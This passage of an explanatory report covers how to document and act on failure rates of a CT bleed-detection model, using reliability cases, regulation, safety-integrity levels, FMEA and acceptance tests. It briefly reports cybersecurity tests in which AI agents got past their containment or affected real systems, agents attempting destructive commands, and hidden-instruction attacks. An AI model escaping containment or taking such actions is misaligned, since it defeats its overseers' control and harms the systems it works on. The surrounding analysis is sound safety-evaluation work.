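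| Results on portable scanners | 6 misses in 100 bleeds: 6% (95% interval 2.2% to 12.6%) |
| Expected miss rate in use | 2.7% (95% upper bound 5.8%) |
| Dependence between tests | One scan per patient, but all portable scans came from two machines |
| Untested conditions | Patients with metal implants or recent brain surgery, about 2% of bleeds |
| Severity | 3 of the 11 missed bleeds needed surgery within hours: 1 on a fixed scanner, 2 on portable ones |
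| Monitoring trigger | 12 confirmed misses in a month across the hospital group |
| Version | Model 2.1 with its standard alert threshold; tests ended in October 2026 |
| Expiry | October 2027, or earlier if the model, threshold or scanners change, or if the portable share leaves the range from 30% to 50% |

From this entry, the hospital would expect to miss 28 of its 1,040 bleeds a year and would plan for as many as 60. If the documentation summarized the same test only as "The model detected 99% of bleeds", which is true, the hospital would expect to miss about 10.

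The upper bound of 5.8% combines the upper ends of the two intervals, weighted by use:

0.6 × 1.2% + 0.4 × 12.6% = 5.8%

Each upper end has at most a 2.5% chance of falling below the true rate, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%. The result is cautious because both rates are unlikely to be near their upper ends at the same time. The entry lists each scanner type separately, so another hospital can repeat the calculation with its own shares.

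The field on dependence indicates that the interval for portable scanners may be too narrow. Suppose each of the two machines supplied 50 scans, and results from the same machine have a correlation of 0.02. The 100 scans then carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + 49 × 0.02), or about 50, independent ones. Three misses in 50 would give an interval of roughly 1% to 17%. The developer can't measure this correlation well with two machines, but can at least state how many machines there were.

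The results in the other fields apply only to the conditions tested. If the model missed every bleed in the untested 2%, and the bound held for the rest, the miss rate could be as high as 0.98 × 5.8% + 2% = 7.7%. Readers can't allow for this if the documentation reports only the tested results.

The documentation should also count urgent misses separately for each condition. The model missed three urgent bleeds in 1,100 cases, or 0.27%, but the rates were 0.1% on fixed scanners and 2% on portable ones. At this hospital's mix, it would miss an urgent bleed in 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86% of cases, about three times the overall test rate. That estimate is very rough, because the interval for two misses in 100 cases on portable scanners runs from 0.2% to 7.0%.

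The expiry conditions specify when the weighted estimate no longer applies. The expected miss rate is about 2.2% at a portable share of 30% and about 3.3% at 50%. If the share falls outside this range, the counts for each scanner type may still be valid, but someone has to recalculate the overall rate and reset the monthly alarm.

### From an entry to a reliability case

A *reliability case* is a written argument that links a reliability claim to its evidence. Pan and colleagues lay it out as a table with seven elements, and a further column naming the data, analysis or standard behind each one. They fill it in for the Californian road tests of self-driving cars:

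| Element | Californian road tests |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Autonomous driving on public roads under the rules for testers |
| Operational envelope | Public roads in California, December 2017 to November 2019, four companies |
| Failure definition | An exit from autonomous mode, not a crash |
| Metrics | Events per mile, their monthly trend, and overdispersion |
| Testing and data | Field reports that the state requires |
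| Monitoring | Monthly event rate, adjusted for mileage |
| Limits and refresh | Ignores differences between cars; nobody should pool collisions with disengagements |

The evidence column is this layout's main advantage over an ordinary card, because a reader who doubts a trend can trace the claim to the statistical model and then to the event and mileage files. The CT entry would need similar links to the list of test scans, the radiologists' labels and the code that computed the intervals.

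The filled-in example is less complete than the method behind it. The monitoring row lists a rate to watch but not the level at which someone should act. The last row describes the limits of the analysis but gives no date or event that would require new evidence, although Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. The example also has no row for severity. These omissions do little harm in an analysis of old data, but a hospital would need all three missing items before relying on a model.

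Pan and colleagues advise engineers to write the case before they give a system more autonomy. For the hospital, that would mean finishing the case before the model clears any scan without a radiologist. Writing it early also shows which evidence is missing while there is still time to collect that evidence.

### What regulators require

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also cover known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. Annex IV, which Mamirov and colleagues used as a baseline for their scores, lists what belongs in the technical documentation, including test procedures, signed and dated test reports, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Providers keep this documentation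 for the authorities, so a user such as a hospital may never see it.

The Act does not require confidence intervals or a minimum number of tests. As adopted in 2024, it applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Under either schedule, the duties do not yet bind the CT model's developer in December 2026.

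The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further on statistics, but its guidance does not bind developers. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting performance by subgroup and with confidence intervals, and includes an example model card. Its December 2024 guidance explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes to a model approved in advance by submitting a plan that describes the changes and how it will test each one. A hospital could ask for that plan and use it to decide which updates invalidate a reliability entry.

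### Objections to publishing failure rates

Keeping such an entry up to date takes work, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect some engineering teams to see it as an obstacle to fast development. They propose that the software that builds each release also fill in the card from existing records of versions, test results and hazards. This works well for counts and dates, but less well for failure definitions and untested conditions, which someone has to think through for each use. Thousands of risk sections on Hugging Face are identical because copying is easier. For the CT model, most of the work is collecting and labelling 1,100 bleeds, which the developer has to do anyway to know the miss rate. Good documentation may also attract users, as *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports a moderate effect of model cards on downloads.

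A table full of decimals can also make the estimates look more certain than they are. An interval accounts for chance in the sample of scans but not for wrong labels or a changed population, and a busy reader may overlook the fields that mention them. This is a fair criticism of any entry that prints the interval alone, but a weak reason to go back to "99% of bleeds", which is just as exposed to wrong labels and shows no uncertainty. The developer can reduce the risk by rounding the figures and placing the main doubts next to the expected miss rate.

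Selective reporting is harder to handle because every number in a misleading entry can be correct. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on separate sets of 300 bleeds. Each version has a 5% chance of missing none, so there is a 22% chance that at least one gets a perfect result. The developer could publish an upper bound just below 1% for that version and leave out the other four. Registering the test plan in advance and listing every test would expose this, but Reuel and colleagues found no link to a registered plan for any of their 635 benchmarks. Until that changes, a hospital should give more weight to tests the developer did not run.

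A failure rate reveals much less than a working attack, though some developers worry that any list of weaknesses will help attackers. An attacker who knows that hidden instructions succeed 0.41% of the time has an idea of how long to keep trying, but not of what to write. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing the design, the evaluation methods and the general hazards, while sharing the exact attacks only with trusted parties. They recall that critics once raised the same worry about open-source software, where public scrutiny led to faster repairs. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer can often repair a program in days but may have to retrain a model to remove a weakness. For the CT model, knowing about the portable scanners most helps the radiologists who read those scans.

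An old entry can be worse than none if readers take it for a current one. Even a new document may soon need correcting. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists corrections made two days after publication, including to figures that named the wrong model. A hospital that had copied a number into its own files would miss such a correction unless it checked the card again. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest publishing cards in a machine-readable form, so that an organisation can automatically block a release if, for example, a known hazard has no recorded mitigation status. The hospital could check the expiry field in the same way, and have its software alert the radiology department when the model version or the share of portable scans no longer matches the entry.

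## Turning failure estimates into deployment decisions

On the hospital's own mix of scanners, the CT model would miss about 2.7% of bleeds, and the true rate could be as high as 5.8%. To decide what to do with the model, the hospital also has to consider how much harm a miss causes and how many misses it will accept.

### Frequency and severity

Engineers usually define risk as the frequency of a harmful event combined with its severity. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues write it as

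risk ≈ P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Rare catastrophes can dominate the average loss per task without appearing in any test. Suppose an office agent makes a $10 mistake in 1 task in 100 and destroys a database worth $10 million in 1 task in a million. The small mistakes cost 10 cents per task, and the lost databases cost $10. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of including no lost database, so the tester would probably estimate the average loss at 10 cents per task, about 1% of its true value. Pan and colleagues think this pattern is common in AI agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

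Even in a correct average, a thousand bruises can count the same as one death, so safety engineers often set a separate limit for each level of severity. In an invented example from Werling and colleagues, a billion hours of human driving in traffic jams lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. An automated car must have a lower rate than human drivers, by a set margin, for all injuries, for severe injuries and deaths together, and for deaths alone. A car with 100 injuries per billion hours would still fail if 15 of them were fatal.

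The hospital could do the same by setting a limit of 2% of bleeds for all misses and 1% for urgent misses, where the patient needs surgery within hours.

### Numerical targets in safety standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026) gives the failure limits for each level, and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the same limits for systems that seldom have to act.

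| Level | Probability of failure on demand, if demands come less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

These bands are easy to misread. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) describes an accident that would kill one person every 10 years, and a safety function that reduces this to once every 800 years. One label on a slide in the overview rates this function SIL 2, but an 80-fold reduction means a failure probability of 1 in 80, which is SIL 1.

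Using the wrong column is a more serious mistake. The CT model's 2.7% miss rate seems to fall within SIL 1, but the hospital has 1,040 bleeds a year, so the hourly limits apply. Under those limits, even SIL 1 would allow only one missed bleed in about 11 years, or a miss rate below 1 in 12,000.

For aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, links the allowed probability directly to severity.

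| Effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 or less |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous: serious injury or death of a few people | 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 or less |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours, divided among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. A calculated probability up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" it.

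A system can meet the numerical failure target and still violate the FAA's rules, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the calculation's inputs and methods are too uncertain.

### How the standards treat learned components

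Most safety standards require engineers to calculate how often hardware wears out and to limit software errors through development methods that are stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A neural network with a known miss rate of 0.5% fits neither approach, because its errors don't come from wear and its developers can't remove them all.

According to Lundteigen, the current (2010) edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions. A learned model's specification is only implicit in its training data, and nobody can review the model line by line like ordinary code. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, write that the standards advise against AI and do not allow software with an acknowledged probability of breaking a safety requirement.

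Morikawa and Matsubara propose five ways around this: a separate safety monitor, three or more different models, an audited training process, a measured rate of dangerous failures, and a record of successful use. With a good enough monitor, the learned component no longer has to meet the safety target itself. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, gives guidance without prescribing one method. The certification company Nemko lists conventional backups, limits on the AI's outputs and voting among models as its main approaches. Lundteigen reported in July 2026 that work to turn the report into a formal standard was under way.

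Werling and colleagues find a similar gap in the standards for vehicles. Under ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, developers should fix every error they identify, but no perception system detects every pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers such performance limits and suggests dividing a safety target for the whole car among its components, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI, assumes that someone has already done this. BMW therefore had to add its own statistical analysis for a car that lets the driver look away from the road.

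Aviation has no finished standard for machine learning. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes ED-324 in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

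### Failure mode and effects analysis

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a table of the ways a system can fail, with the causes, warning signs and controls for each. Engineers often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to rank the failures. The product can be misleading because the scores only show order. A frequency score of 8 may mean a thousand times as many failures as a 4, but it only doubles the product.

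Measured rates avoid this problem. For a year with 1,040 bleeds, 40% of them on portable scanners, the hospital's table could begin like this:

| Failure | Warning sign | Control | Expected per year | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleed, portable scanner | Confirmed misses on that scanner | Restrict use or add review | 25 | 8 |
| Missed bleed, fixed scanner | Later diagnoses | Radiologist's reading | 3 | 0.6 |
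| Missed bleed, patient with a metal implant or recent brain surgery | None yet | Exclude or test | 0 to 21 | Unknown |
| Scan lost before anyone reads it | Scan waits 30 minutes | Timer alert | 0.1 | Unknown |

Portable scanners clearly come first. The range for untested patients is also important because it shows that nobody has measured this rate, which a guessed score would have hidden.

Pan and colleagues extend failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI agents. Their table includes unsafe actions, which can result from unclear instructions or excessive permissions. An attempted destructive command is a warning sign, and controls include a separate program that checks each action and a way to undo it. Testers can measure how often the agent attempts such commands and how often the check blocks them. If an agent attempts one in 5 of 1,000 tasks and the check blocks 99% of them, about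 5 in 100,000 tasks end in an unsafe action. Testers need to measure the 99% on the agent's own attempts, because a check that stops obvious commands may miss the ones the agent uses.

### The hospital's decision

The hospital compares its 2% limit with the upper end of the 95% interval, so that a model can't easily pass by luck.

| Option | Estimated miss rate | Upper limit | Below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
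| Use on all scanners, judged by the pooled test result | 1.0% | 1.8% | Yes, but for the wrong mix of scans |
| Use on all scanners, with the hospital's own mix | 2.7% | 5.8% | No |
| Use on fixed scanners only | 0.5% | 1.2% | Yes |
| Use on all scanners, with prompt review of portable scans that the model clears | 0.9% | 1.9% | Barely |

Restricting the model to fixed scanners passes comfortably. It also meets the limit on urgent misses, with one urgent miss in 1,000 bleeds and an upper limit of 0.6%. Choosing the better of two groups after seeing the results can make the model look better than it is, but the 1.2% upper limit already allows for this, because the upper limits for the two groups both hold at once with 95% confidence.

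The restriction also has to exclude the untested patients. Werling and colleagues suggest a quick check for such cases, in which we assume the system fails every time and see whether the total risk is still acceptable. It isn't acceptable here, because if patients with implants or recent surgery account for 2% of bleeds and the model misses all of those bleeds, the miss rate on fixed scanners rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

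Staff may also send some portable scans to the model by mistake. Even with both miss rates at their upper limits, the overall miss rate stays below 2% as long as portable scans account for no more than about 7% of the bleeds the model handles.

**Added review** means a radiologist promptly reads every portable scan the model clears, about 20 a day. If radiologists overlook 24% of the bleeds that the model missed, as in the earlier example of shared difficult cases, the two together miss 6% × 24% = 1.4% of portable bleeds. But the 24% is uncertain, and if it were 42%, the upper limit for the whole hospital would be 2.8%.

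More testing of the same model is unlikely to help. Even if it detected all of the next 100 bleeds on portable scanners, the hospital's upper limit would only fall to 3.3%. To pass, the model would need to detect about 300 in a row, and collecting that many would take nine months. A model with a true miss rate of 6% has almost no chance of doing that. A retrained version would start a new record and could pass after about 115 bleeds on portable scanners without a miss, provided new tests showed it was still as good on fixed scanners.

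**Refusal** would prevent the model's errors, but the hospital would lose early alerts for about 620 bleeds a year on fixed scanners, where the evidence is good. Refusal makes sense only if the hospital can't enforce the restriction.

The best choice on these figures is to use the model on fixed scanners and have radiologists read portable scans promptly without its help. The hospital can still run the model on portable scans in the background, with its results hidden from staff, to measure how often radiologists find the bleeds it misses. It needs that number before it can rely on added review.

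### Two ways an acceptance test can go wrong

A test can accept a model that is too unreliable or reject one that is good enough. If the hospital accepts a model only when the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is below 2%, the binomial formula gives the chance of each error.

| Bleeds tested | Misses allowed | Chance of accepting a model that misses 2% | Chance of rejecting one that misses 1% | Chance of rejecting one that misses 0.5% |
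|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.7% | 80% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 47 | 5% | 0.1% | Almost none |

The rule keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a model at or below 5% for any size of test, but a small test rejects many good models. With 300 bleeds, a model with a quarter of the allowed error rate fails almost half the time, so failing a test of that size is weak evidence that a model is bad. The hospital should decide how good a model must be for a wrong rejection to be unacceptable, then choose a test large enough that such a model is likely to pass.

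The 5% accounts only for chance error, and only if the test scans resemble those in actual use. Suppose the true miss rates are 0.5% on fixed scanners and 6% on portable ones, and the hospital tests the model on 1,100 bleeds, 100 of them on portable scans. The rule allows 14 misses, and the model would make 11 on average, so it would pass about 85% of the time. Yet it would miss 2.7% of bleeds in use if 40% of the hospital's bleeds are on portable scans. A larger test with the same mix would be more likely to pass the model, because its true miss rate on that mix is below 2%.

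### Deciding on responses in advance

People who have come to depend on a tool may explain away an alarm, so the hospital should agree on its responses before the model goes into use.

The restriction changes the alarm itself. With only 0.6 misses a month expected on fixed scanners across the hospital group, the old alarm at 12 would almost never sound. A new plan could be:

| Trigger | Response |
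|---|---|
| 3 confirmed misses in a month, or any urgent miss | Investigate: check for changes in software, scanner settings and patients, and reread a sample of cleared scans |
| 4 confirmed misses in a month, or a pattern in one group | Narrow use: turn the model off for the affected scanners or patients, or for everyone if there is no pattern |
| More misses after an update | Roll back to the previous version |
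| A fault that could affect every scan | Turn the model off and read scans in the ordinary order |

If the miss rate stays at 0.5%, a trigger at three misses gives a false alarm about once every three and a half years, and a trigger at four gives one about every 25 years. If the rate rises to 2%, the group will reach three misses after 2.3 months on average and four after 4.5, plus the time it takes to confirm them. Investigating takes little effort, so the group can start an investigation at three misses.

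Werling and colleagues give a precedent for narrowing use when they mention turning off an automated driving system on stretches of road where field data show more risk than expected. For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend responses that grow with severity: extra logging, pausing the task, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action and isolating the system. These have to work within seconds, because an agent can do a lot of damage before a monthly count is available.

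A rollback works only if the update caused the problem. If a scanner's new settings caused it, the old version may do just as badly. The hospital also has to keep the old version ready and check that that version's test results still apply.

Lundteigen describes a similar routine in industrial plants, where engineers recalculate failure rates from service records. If equipment fails more than expected, they test it more often. She points out that the extra testing makes up for poor reliability but doesn't improve the equipment. Similarly, rereading more scans would help the hospital find missed bleeds sooner, but the model would still miss them. Plants also arrange substitute protection before they take a safety function out of service. For the hospital, that means having enough radiologists available on the day it turns the model off.

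### The dispute over numerical risk estimates

Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate numbers usually lead to more consistent decisions than words alone, and that they translate directly into requirements for engineers. Not everyone agrees that decisions like these should rest on numbers, but critics can check a number. Anyone who doubts the 2.7% can ask where the 40% share of portable scans came from and recalculate the result with another value. A limit of 2% is also easier to enforce than a promise of "acceptable performance".

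Critics reply that a calculation covers only the failures someone thought of. The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, in which the specification was the main cause of 44%. Testing a system against a faulty specification won't reveal the fault. Advanced AI makes the problem worse because it can fail in new ways. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their containment or affected real systems. A risk table written before those tests might not have included such behavior. The FAA's ban on single failures that cause catastrophes is a partial answer, because it doesn't depend on a correct probability estimate.

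A failure rate measured in ordinary use is also a poor guide to how often a model will fail under attack. The success rate of a single attack can still inform a deployment decision. At the 0.41% rate in the earlier example, limiting an attacker to 10 independent attempts instead of 200 would cut the chance of at least one success from 56% to 4%. These figures don't hold if the attacker learns from each attempt or finds a better method.

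Developers can also game thresholds. A developer who has to show a miss rate below 2% can add easy scans to the test or stop counting missed faint bleeds. The hospital can prevent much of this by defining failure and setting the mix of scans before the test, and by choosing the scans itself.

A precise number can also inspire too much confidence. The 61508 Association first calculates that a system protecting a plant from excess pressure would fail to work 1 time in 777. For the same equipment, the result becomes 1 in 295 after allowing for more shared failures and for routine tests that miss some faults. Critics can point out that the first figure was far too optimistic, though advocates can answer that the calculation made the missing assumptions visible and that the decision would not change, because both results fall within SIL 2.

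Estimates of the harm from advanced AI are much less certain. Suppose an analyst multiplies the number of criminals who try to use a model for an attack, the share who succeed because of its help, and the damage per success. If each of these could vary tenfold, the product could vary a thousandfold. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel out, the middle 95% of results spans a factor of about 90. Such an estimate can't show that a model meets a strict limit. It can still help compare safeguards, because halving the number of successful attacks halves the expected damage whatever the total is, as long as the attacks prevented are no less damaging than the rest.

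The FAA's approach also seems the most defensible for AI. It treats meeting the numerical guidelines as some evidence that a design is safe, but not necessarily enough. The hospital can likewise rule out a use when the failure estimate is too high, as the 5.8% is for portable scans. If the estimate is acceptable, the hospital would still check whether anyone has tested the model on the kinds of patients it will see, whether staff can enforce the restriction, and whether radiologists can take over when the model is turned off.
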